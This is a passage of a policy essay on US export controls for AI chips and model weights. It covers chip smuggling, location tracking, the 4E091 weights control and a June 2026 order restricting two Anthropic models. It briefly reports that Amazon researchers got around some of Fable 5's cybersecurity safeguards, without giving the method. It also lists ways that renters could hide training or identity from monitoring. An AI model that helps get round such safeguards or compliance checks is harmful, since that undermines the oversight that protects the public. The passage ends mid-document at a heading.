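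BIS presumes knowledge when an operator does not answer, so an operator that stays silent could lose its supply of chips. The presumption is less effective against false answers. A supplier that receives plausible ownership papers and has no reason to doubt them probably lacks the knowledge that triggers the license requirement, even if the papers are forged.

A customer can hide its identity behind a shell company, which has no real business and signs contracts for someone else. It can also use a reseller, which rents chips in bulk and passes them on, so the operator sees only one account. Tan adds that virtual private networks can hide where users log in from. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Katten, advises operators to get written statements of what customers will do with the chips, forbid resale to restricted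 companies, and reserve the right to audit customers and cut them off. Operators should also add up the computing power that each group of related customers uses across linked sites.

Large rentals are harder to disguise. At $2 per chip-hour, 757 H100s running all year would cost

757 × 2 × 8,760 ≈ $13 million

A new company with no staff or product would struggle to explain that bill, and the operator could ask where the money came from. A company that has a real business but also rents chips for a Chinese partner is harder to detect.

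Officials who know who a customer is must still decide how much its connections matter. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a *New York Times* investigation of the licenses for H200 sales to China, which found that the Commerce Department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies as buyers or server assemblers, including some with ties to blacklisted companies or military suppliers. Officials may have known about the ties and approved the sales anyway, so the finding does not prove that their screening failed.

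### The customer-identification rule proposed in 2024

The remote access rule does not cover data centers inside the United States. In January 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control them), much as banks do. The companies would have recorded customers' names, addresses, sources of payment and IP addresses, and required their foreign resellers to do the same. The rule would also have let BIS restrict accounts from particular countries or customers.

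The proposal also required cloud companies to tell BIS when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. It relied on two presidential orders. Trump had ordered the identity checks in January 2021, mainly to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers. Biden added the requirement to report training runs in October 2023, with an initial threshold of 10^26 operations.

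Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports. His own order stayed in force, but BIS did not turn the identity checks into a final rule. American cloud companies still screen customers against sanctions lists and for fraud, but they have no general duty to trace the owners of a foreign company that rents chips in Virginia.

### What a provider can infer about the work

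An operator can learn a lot about a customer's work without reading any of its data. For billing, it already records how many chips each customer uses and for how long, which sets an upper limit on the amount of computation. If a customer rents 2,000 H100s for 90 days, at their 16-bit peak they could perform

2,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP

At 40% utilization the total would be about 6 × 10^24. That is enough computation to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 but not one like GPT-5, which took more than four times the theoretical limit. Using 8-bit numbers would double the limit, but that would still be too low for GPT-5. The bill does not show whether the customer trained a model.

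Network traffic and power use can help distinguish training a model from serving a finished one to the public. In ordinary training, chips exchange results after every step, which produces heavy, regular traffic inside the data center and little traffic to the outside. A company serving a model receives a stream of requests and sends back answers, usually more during the day than at night.

Power use also rises and falls as training chips pause to exchange data and then resume. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that these pauses could change a data center's power use by tens of megawatts at once. *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2024) compared clusters at Microsoft. Power use in training clusters peaked at 97% of capacity and could jump by 37.5% of capacity within two seconds. In clusters running finished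 models, the figures were 79% and 9%.

Those differences are large enough to distinguish typical training from typical use. But the researchers were studying how many servers a power supply could support, and the users had no reason to hide what they were doing. A customer that wanted to disguise training could fill the pauses with pointless calculations, though it would pay for the wasted electricity and computing time. Some legitimate technology has a similar effect. Nvidia's GB300 racks store energy to even out the power they draw from the grid, and methods such as DiLoCo reduce network traffic between sites.

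Reinforcement learning is a more basic problem, because most of the chips may be generating attempts at tasks while only a few adjust the model's weights. An operator could correctly conclude that 90% of the chips were running a model and still miss that the customer was training one.

The remote access rule mostly avoids this difficulty because it counts computing power regardless of its use. The type of work still matters for the recommendation system exemption and in cases where a customer from an unrestricted country trains a model for a Chinese company. Power and traffic measurements cannot show who will receive a model and are weak evidence that a system only recommends products, so operators have to rely mainly on contracts, customers' statements and audits.

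### Reporting large training runs

Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) set out a broader role for cloud companies in *Governing Through the Cloud*, building on Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal for customer checks. They suggested that providers protect models and hardware from theft, keep records of large users, verify what customers claim about their work, and cut off those who break the rules. Providers would also report customers who exceed a computing threshold set by a government.

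One advantage is that a small number of companies own most of the large clusters and can check a developer's claims against their own records. But to catch developers that split their work among providers, a government would have to collect reports about smaller rentals and match customers across companies, which makes reliable ownership information more important.

Governments have since adopted parts of the idea, mostly by putting duties on developers instead of cloud companies. In September 2024 BIS proposed quarterly reports from companies that train very large models or own very large clusters, but that proposal also depended on the Biden order that Trump revoked. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 starts to apply at 10^26. A developer knows what it trained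 better than its cloud provider does, but if only the developer reports, the government has nothing to check the report against. The remote access rule requires data centers to keep records about their customers, but not to report individual training runs.

### How many chips are smuggled

Knowing the customer does not help if the servers have left the building. Grunewald and Fist (2025), writing for the Center for a New American Security in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If all of those were H100s, they would have

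140,000 × 15,832 ≈ 2.2 billion TPP

or nearly as much as the low estimate for the INF Tech, Tencent and Apex rentals combined. The true figure could be many times higher or lower, because nobody has a count of smuggled chips and the estimate depends on reports of individual deals.

The office of Senator Mike Rounds says reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the diversion authorities and the press had found was "insignificant" compared with the computing power China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). This covers only detected diversion, which is bound to be less than the total.

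One prosecution gives firmer numbers. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they used false paperwork about the goods and their recipients to export, or try to export, at least $160 million in H100s and H200s. At $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, that would be about 5,300 to 6,400 chips, with seven or eight times the computing power that the remote access rule allows without a license. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that in March 2026 prosecutors charged three other people with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars, though the charges alone don't prove that they did.

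### Measuring where a chip is

An inspector can check a chip's location over the internet by timing a reply. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, and the signal has to go there and back:

maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time / 2

Each millisecond therefore corresponds to at most 100 kilometers. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 3 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 300 kilometers away. A chip in Johor could pass that test, but a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. An operator can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away but can't make the signal travel faster.

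Routers and indirect cables add delay, so a chip may appear farther away than it is. The inspector needs a trusted server fairly close to each data center, or several around it. The method also works less well near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from China, so a chip that replies to a server in Hanoi in 2 milliseconds could still be in China.

The timing only locates whatever sends the reply. A smuggler could leave a small computer in Johor to reply in place of a chip in Shenzhen. To prevent this, the chip must sign each reply with a secret key built into its hardware. Firmware, the basic software that controls the chip, can do the signing. The check then depends on nobody extracting the key or altering the firmware.

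Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software uses some of these methods. According to Nvidia, operators install the software on their servers, and it sends data about the chips to Nvidia. On Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, the hardware signs a record of its firmware, which Nvidia compares with the expected values every day or on demand. The check does not work on Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system also uses communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be.

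If someone disconnects a chip or removes the program, Nvidia can see that the reports have stopped but not where the chip went. A repair or a network failure could look the same at first. INF Tech's rented chips would pass a location test, because they are supposed to be in Jakarta.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require checks like these, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. Eastland reports that by 4 December lawmakers had cleared it for inclusion in the annual defense bill, though it was not yet law.

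The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose signals from the chips, inspections of data centers or written declarations by companies, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains.

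The choice of method will largely determine how much the law accomplishes. A written declaration is of little use against an owner willing to lie. Inspections can find missing servers, but Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal background, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits, not random ones. An operator who knows the date could borrow servers to fill the gaps. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits to prevent this kind of preparation. Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found signals from the chips to be the cheapest option.

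The committee's text gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement, so a law passed in December 2026 might not affect shipments until late 2027. The requirement applies when someone exports or transfers a chip, so a chip already in a foreign data center could stay there untracked as long as no one transferred it.

In March 2026, the chip industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account. Nvidia's actions a few weeks later made it harder to argue that tracking was impossible.

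### Nvidia's own measures

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that it had presented as optional a year earlier. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software monitors more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will continue to check products at customers' sites after delivery.

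That is a small part of what Nvidia sells. At the roughly $43,000 per chip that Indosat paid for the servers in Jakarta, Nvidia's quarterly data center revenue is equivalent to sales of about 2.5 million chips, or 25 times as many. The comparison is rough because revenue includes networking equipment and prices vary. The requirement also applies only to neoclouds, and it isn't obvious whether Nvidia would count Indosat, a telecommunications company that rents out chips, as one.

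TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not said what will happen to customers that do not comply. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia also has not given a timetable or explained exactly how it will verify locations during government audits. Nvidia could refuse to sell more chips to an operator whose servers disappear from the system. This would matter to a neocloud that wants to grow, but a company set up to smuggle one large shipment would have less to lose.

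### Staff and money at BIS

BIS staff have to read the reports, investigate missing servers and decide whom to punish. The bureau had fewer than 600 employees in the mid-2020s. Congress gave it $191 million for fiscal year 2024 and $235 million for 2026 to cover all dual-use exports, not only chips. Alibaba's subsidiary Apex placed a single order with Megaspeed for Blackwell systems worth more than six times the bureau's 2026 budget. Grunewald and Fist noted in 2025 that one BIS export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

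Tan cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, that BIS was already stretched thin enforcing hardware controls. The remote access rule adds license applications, monthly shipment reports and filings for recommendation systems. Suppliers and data centers can do much of the initial screening, but BIS still has to check whether they did it honestly.

Investigations can also be slow. BIS blacklisted Megaspeed about two years after American authorities began looking into it. According to a *Times* report cited by Lau and colleagues, Commerce Department agents investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. More staff would help with ordinary delays but would not stop senior officials from moving a case elsewhere.

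In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would pay people to report smuggling. Informants whose original information led to a penalty could receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected, and BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report. An employee who sees workers replacing the labels on servers may be a better source than any location signal. The bill still needed the House's approval.

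### Privacy and cost

Cloud companies cite privacy as one reason for not monitoring what customers run, although Tan notes that they have the technical ability. Customers have good reasons to object to monitoring. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop their own AI models and also rent chips to competitors, who would not want a rival to know when a large training run starts or how long it lasts. A foreign data center may also be reluctant to give its customer list to an American supplier.

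Most of the proposed checks don't require reading a customer's code or data, and providers already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long, for billing. A law could limit reports to customers above a threshold and forbid companies from using the information commercially. An independent auditor could hold ownership records so that competitors never see them. These measures would reduce the intrusion but not remove it, because the size and timing of a customer's computing are sensitive.

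Nvidia has also objected on security grounds. In August 2025 it said its chips should not have "kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could use them, as Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. This argument is stronger against remotely disabling a chip than against locating it. The Fleet Intelligence program only reads data, and Nvidia has published its source code so that customers can inspect it. Under the Chip Security Act, the government could learn that a chip was in the wrong country but could not turn it off. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a license before connecting. Nvidia's objection would apply much more directly to that bill.

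The extra checks also cost money and delay sales. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, which has a regional hub in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". But he said his company would gladly use Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. BIS could reduce the burden by giving faster decisions to operators that accept tracking and surprise inspections.

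Tan warns that costly checks could push foreign data centers toward Chinese chips. That risk will grow as Chinese production increases. For now, China has few AI chips to export, so an operator that refuses American conditions would struggle to find enough to fill a large data center.

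## Controlling model weights as an exported item

Location checks work for chips because each chip can only be in one place, while a model's weights can be in several at once. The American control list has included weights only once, under entry 4E091, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced in January 2025 in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, better known as the Diffusion Rule. BIS never enforced the entry, but it is detailed enough to show how such a control would work.

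BIS argued that weights are the hardest part of a model to replace, because a competitor can often find the architecture in published research. Anyone with the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping with weapons.

### What counted toward 10^26 operations

The entry covered any model whose training took 10^26 or more operations. BIS counted the initial training and everything after it, including fine-tuning, but not data collection and preparation. The entry's technical notes use the usual figure of six operations per parameter per token of training data, so a model with a trillion active parameters would reach 10^26 operations after about 16.7 trillion tokens.

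BIS had a special rule for distillation, in which one model trains on another's answers. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations used to generate that data toward the model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it.

This could have odd results. Suppose a laboratory trains a closed model with 9.6 × 10^25 operations, then trains a small one with 5 × 10^24, mostly on the large model's answers. Even without the cost of generating the answers, the small model's total is

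9.6 × 10^25 + 5 × 10^24 = 1.01 × 10^26

The laboratory could export the large model freely, but the small one would be controlled.

### The exclusions for open models

BIS excluded published weights from the control. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations and considered the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of open models outweighed the risks "for now", and gave safety research and translation software as examples of the benefits.

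A second exclusion covered some closed models. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a more powerful one was free to download. It therefore excluded any model trained with fewer operations than someone using the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open-weight model. Common benchmarks would determine which open model was best. This threshold could rise as open models improved, but BIS did not want it to fall as training methods became more efficient. Exporters could classify their own models using guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to classify them.

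BIS also let companies fine-tune an open model and keep the result private. The additional training could use up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or 25% of the number needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. BIS's explanation gives the fixed amount as 2 × 10^25, probably by mistake, since 2.5 × 10^25 is exactly a quarter of the 10^26 trigger.

### Three models put through the test

Suppose the best open-weight model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, and no published method could match it with fewer. The table shows how the entry applies to a closed frontier model, to private versions of the open model, and to the closed model again after someone publishes a better open one.

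| Model | Total operations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier model | 2 × 10^26 | Controlled |
| Open model, fine-tuned with 2 × 10^25 operations | 1.1 × 10^26 | Not controlled |
| Open model, fine-tuned with 3 × 10^25 operations | 1.2 × 10^26 | Controlled |
| Closed model, after publication of a better open model that takes 3 × 10^26 to match | 2 × 10^26 | Not controlled |
| Closed model, after publication of a better open model that takes 5 × 10^24 to match | 2 × 10^26 | Controlled |

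Ordinary fine-tuning would use very little of the allowance. Turning Covenant-72B into a chatbot took about 6.4 × 10^21 operations, or 1/3,900 of the allowance. The allowance also mattered only if the open model was already very large, because a developer starting from a model trained with less than 7.5 × 10^25 operations could use all of it and still be below 10^26.

The last row shows a flaw in the exclusion for closed models. BIS described it as covering closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, but the entry compares the computation used to train the models, not their abilities. If a developer published a better model trained with less computation, the closed model would stay controlled even though nobody would have a reason to steal it. DeepSeek-V3 beat the original GPT-4 on many tests despite using far less training computation, which suggests that this could easily happen.

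### Who could receive controlled weights

The rule required a license to export controlled weights to any destination. Under a license exception, companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 allies in the rule's top tier could receive weights anywhere outside Macau and the embargoed countries if they stored them securely. BIS would review applications for companies headquartered elsewhere with a presumption of denial. In one passage BIS said the presumption applied to every application, but the regulation itself limited it to companies headquartered outside the United States and those allies.

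BIS said it was so strict because a single leak could give a terrorist organization permanent use of a model, and because ordinary computers can copy and send the file.

The control also covered models trained abroad. A new foreign direct product rule treated a foreign data center as a factory, with the chips as major components and the weights as the product. If the chips were on the American control list and subject to American jurisdiction, so were the weights, even after further training on other chips.

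Poland was not among the 18 allies. A Polish company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations on Nvidia chips in Warsaw could have kept the weights there or sent them to a German company under the exception. But it would have needed an American license to copy them to its own branch in Prague, and BIS would have refused that license by default.

### Security conditions on storage

To use the exception, a company had to store the weights in a facility that met the federal government's "high" standard for cloud security, with a yearly check by an outside assessor. The server rooms could not have windows, and the weights had to be on devices that no other organization used. The company had to vet everyone with access and could not admit people who had worked for the Chinese government or military. Former employees of Chinese companies needed extra vetting.

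The most unusual condition limited how fast data could leave. For each interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, the company had to set a maximum output rate and enforce it. If the rate was high enough to extract the weights within six months, the company could allow access only through a narrow interface designed for a purpose such as answering questions. For weights of one terabyte, the cutoff would be

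10^12 bytes / (182.5 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

A popular chatbot sends out much more than that. A million tokens per second, at about four bytes each, would be 4 million bytes per second, or 63 times the cutoff. Chatbot companies already give customers a narrow interface, so the condition would mainly have affected employees and internal software that could read the weights directly.

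These conditions would have made theft harder only for weights stored abroad. Keeping weights in California is not an export, so the conditions would not have applied there, and a laboratory could have protected the original at its headquarters less well than its foreign copies.

### Which models would have met the criteria

In January 2025 BIS described models trained with 10^26 operations as "the next generation", which implies that it did not think any existing model met the threshold. It chose not to control smaller models because companies already stored them around the world and foreign developers could supply similar ones, so it thought controls would be ineffective. Officials considered some abilities of the smaller models concerning but expected the next generation to be much more dangerous.

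Developers soon had enough hardware to pass the trigger. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in

10^26 / (100,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds

or about 29 days. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations for Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. On that estimate, Grok 4 would have been controlled unless matching the best open-weight model took even more computation.

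GPT-5 might not have been controlled, because the estimate of its training compute that Rahman collected, 6.6 × 10^25 operations, is a third below the trigger. OpenAI has not published the figure, and the entry's broad definition of training could have raised it. For example, if GPT-5 was trained on answers from an earlier closed model, that model's training might have counted too. Because outsiders rarely know such details, BIS would have depended on laboratories to count honestly.

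### Computation or measured abilities

BIS called training computation "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, and it has practical advantages. A developer plans how much computation to use before training starts, so it knows early whether it will need a license. An official can check the developer's figure against records of its chips and electricity. Nobody has to determine whether the model can help make a weapon.

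But a model trained with more computation isn't always stronger. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, a weaker model it had released about five months earlier. If GPT-4.5 was above 10^26 and GPT-5 below it, the entry would have controlled the weaker model and left out the stronger one.

Training computation is an even worse measure of the danger posed by specialized models. BIS's own examples of dangerous models included one trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences. ESM3, a leading protein model from 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, a hundredth of the 4E091 threshold. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but 4E091 had no equivalent.

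A government could instead require a license for models that pass certain tests, such as planning a cyberattack or helping a novice make a pathogen. The ENFORCE Act, a bill that a House committee approved in 2024, would have defined controlled AI systems partly by whether they substantially lowered the barriers to such activities. Testing for these abilities is closer to what officials worry about, but the results depend on how hard the testers try. A developer that wants to avoid the control has little reason to try hard, and someone else may later bring out an ability that the tests missed. An exporter also needs to know clearly whether a model requires a license before sending the file.

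The two approaches work better together. The government can use training computation to decide which general models to test, with a lower threshold for biological models, and use the results to decide which models need a license. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 uses the 10^26 figure in roughly this way, to select models for a federal testing program before deployment. The bill is not an export control, but its tests could support one. BIS said it would consider better measures as they became available.

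The open-weight exclusion in 4E091 relied on benchmarks of general performance, so an open model could match a closed one overall while being much worse at cyberattacks. Publishing the open model could then have released the closed one from the control, even though thieves still had a good reason to want the closed model. Adding tests would not solve this problem. A better exclusion would compare models on the particular abilities that justified the control.

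Because the control excluded published weights, a developer could have posted its weights online without a license. To send the same weights privately to one bank in Brazil, it would have needed a license that BIS would presumptively refuse. Few companies would give away a model worth billions of dollars to avoid a license application, but the control depended on developers having commercial reasons to keep their weights secret, and it could not have stopped a developer that wanted to publish them.

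### Running a model from a foreign data center

If a laboratory in San Francisco wants to serve its Brazilian customers from a data center in São Paulo, it has to copy the model's weights there. This is an export even if the laboratory owns the servers and the customers only receive answers. BIS does not normally treat storing technology abroad with proper end-to-end encryption as an export, but a server has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

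The laboratory could have used the exception for its own data center if the data center met the security conditions. It could probably have rented space from an American cloud company too, but not from a Brazilian one, because the exception did not cover recipients headquartered in Brazil. The laboratory could also have run the model in Virginia and served Brazilian customers from there without a license, with only a slight delay in the answers, since BIS imposed no new restrictions on using a model over a network.

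The control therefore targeted theft and diversion of the weights, not foreigners' use of the model, so it cost American companies much less than a ban on foreign customers would have. But it did nothing to stop customers from misusing the model's answers or collecting them to train a rival model.

A multinational laboratory would have had to do several things it might not otherwise do:

- count the computation for every model, including the models that supplied its training data
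- check who owned each company that received or hosted the weights
- bring its foreign data centers up to the security standard by 15 January 2026
- review the staff who could enter those buildings or systems

BIS exempted permanent employees of any nationality from the entry's license requirement for deemed exports if their company was headquartered in the United States or a favored country. This spared laboratories a large burden, because many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens. Laboratories would still have had to consider short-term visitors with access to the weights.

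American cloud companies also had to watch for exports by their customers. For example, a provider might help the Texas subsidiary of an Emirati company train a controlled model. Giving the subsidiary the weights in Texas was not an export, but the subsidiary might then send them to its parent. BIS told cloud companies to treat such a customer as a warning sign and ask whether it planned to export the model. A provider that ignored the sign could have been liable for helping with a violation.

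### Encryption code and free speech

A rule against sending information abroad may conflict with the First Amendment, which limits the American government's power to restrict speech. Courts dealt with this problem in the 1990s, when the government required licenses to export strong encryption software. The State Department let the engineer Philip Karn export a book containing encryption source code, but not a disk with the same code. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a federal judge upheld the restriction on the disk because the government was trying to keep foreigners from using encryption, not to suppress ideas about it.

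Other courts gave programmers more protection. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three appeals judges ruled that source code can be speech, since cryptographers use it to explain their ideas. They struck down the licensing system as a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but said judges must consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

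The higher courts never settled the matter. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the *Bernstein* opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but in January 2000 the government began requiring only notice before people published encryption source code, and the rehearing never took place. The opinion is therefore influential but not binding.

Weights are easier than source code to describe as functional rather than expressive. People write and read source code, while training produces billions of numbers that nobody can read as an explanation. A researcher who wants to explain how a model works can publish a paper and the training code instead of the weights. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the law targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

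Opponents of a control can answer that researchers study weights directly and share them so that others can check their results. They could also point to how BIS classified weights. A note in the regulations says the government controls encryption software "because of its functional capacity, and not because of any informational value", and treats it like equipment. BIS wrote no similar note for weights and classified them as technology, the part of the control list meant for information. That would make it somewhat awkward for the government to argue in court that weights are like equipment.

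Entry 4E091 would probably have survived a free-speech challenge because it let anyone publish model weights. It restricted companies moving secret model weights between private data centers, and they would have struggled to show that they were trying to communicate with the public. A license requirement for publishing open weights would be much more vulnerable, since a developer would need permission to release its work, as Bernstein did. BIS left open the possibility of controlling open-weight models if the risks grew.

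### Removal and later proposals

Companies were supposed to start complying with the Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. Shortly before that date, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The weights entry stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the remote access rule removed it in November 2026. That rule also removed related provisions, including the foreign direct product rule for weights and the license exception for allies, according to Holland & Knight.

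BIS never enforced the entry, so no license decisions or court rulings show whether laboratories would have counted computation honestly or whether the security conditions were practical. Most criticism of the Diffusion Rule concerned its limits on chips, so the rule's failure is weak evidence for or against the weights control.

Unpublished American weights still fall under the EAR as unlisted technology. A laboratory generally needs a license to send them to a comprehensively embargoed country such as Iran, to a company on the Entity List, or to anyone for use in weapons of mass destruction. It usually needs no license to send them to an ordinary company elsewhere, even in China. The government can also restrict particular models. In June 2026, it ordered limits on foreign access to two models from Anthropic, an American AI company.

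Hawley proposed a much broader control in January 2025, in a bill to ban exports of AI technology to China. Unlike 4E091, the bill would cover models regardless of how much computation their training took. That would avoid the problems of measuring computation, but it would also restrict weak models that pose no particular danger. Because the ban would apply only to China, it would not stop a company from sending weights to a poorly protected data center in another country.

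BIS could also restore a narrower entry without a new law, since it created 4E091 under its existing powers in the Export Control Reform Act. Companies and researchers have until 19 January 2027 to suggest one in comments on the remote access rule. The most useful changes would be to compare closed and open models by their dangerous abilities and to add a lower threshold for biological models. BIS would have more trouble requiring the same security inside the United States, because its powers cover exports.

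## The June 2026 order restricting foreign access to two Anthropic models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Customers could send requests to the models over the internet but did not receive the weights. Three days later the Commerce Department required a license before any foreign person could access either model, and treated this remote use as an export. Entry 4E091 had deliberately left remote use uncontrolled.

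### From the release to the withdrawal of the order

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two products share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of vetted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

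Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a license for exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

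Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to a law firm's account on Mondaq. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the list at more than 100 American institutions. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5, which had remained unavailable, returned the next day with an additional safeguard.

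Anthropic said it was still working with the government to give more American and foreign partners access to Mythos 5, and National Law Review described the model in July as limited to approved US institutions. The license requirement had ended, so this limit seems to have rested on an understanding between Anthropic and officials. Anthropic had never planned to offer Mythos 5 to the public, but the government now had a say in which partners could use it.

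### What the government and Anthropic disagreed about

Lutnick gave no reasons in the letter. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, later gave the government's side. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes his account. Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He described the weakness as serious enough to help someone operate a cyberweapon, and the order as a last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

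Officials also worried about China. Nolan mentions reports of unauthorized Chinese access, and Semafor reports concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. The claim that a China-linked group had used Mythos comes from a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised it, according to Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?*

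Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the weakness was narrow and had exposed only minor, known flaws. It added that no developer can make a model completely resistant to such techniques, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants them to do it through a transparent process set out in law.

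The order also came during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought to keep the Pentagon from using them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the export order as further punishment. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged that suspicion by citing the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. But Amazon's report gave officials an independent reason to act, and they withdrew the order while the Pentagon dispute was still in court.

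### The legal grounds

Lutnick cited two provisions, which lawyers at Mayer Brown describe on Mondaq. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

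Section 744.22 is an odd basis for a worldwide order because it covers only particular users in particular countries. Under the order, Anthropic needed a license to serve even a nurse in Toronto. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not identify any military-intelligence use. The government could argue that a narrower order would be easy to evade because spies can pose as ordinary users. But they can also pose as Americans, and the same argument would justify a worldwide license requirement for any product that a foreign intelligence service might want.

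Section 4817 fits the technology better, but it requires review by other agencies and public notice. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether his department had taken both steps and, if not, what allowed it to skip them.

### Whether using a model is an export

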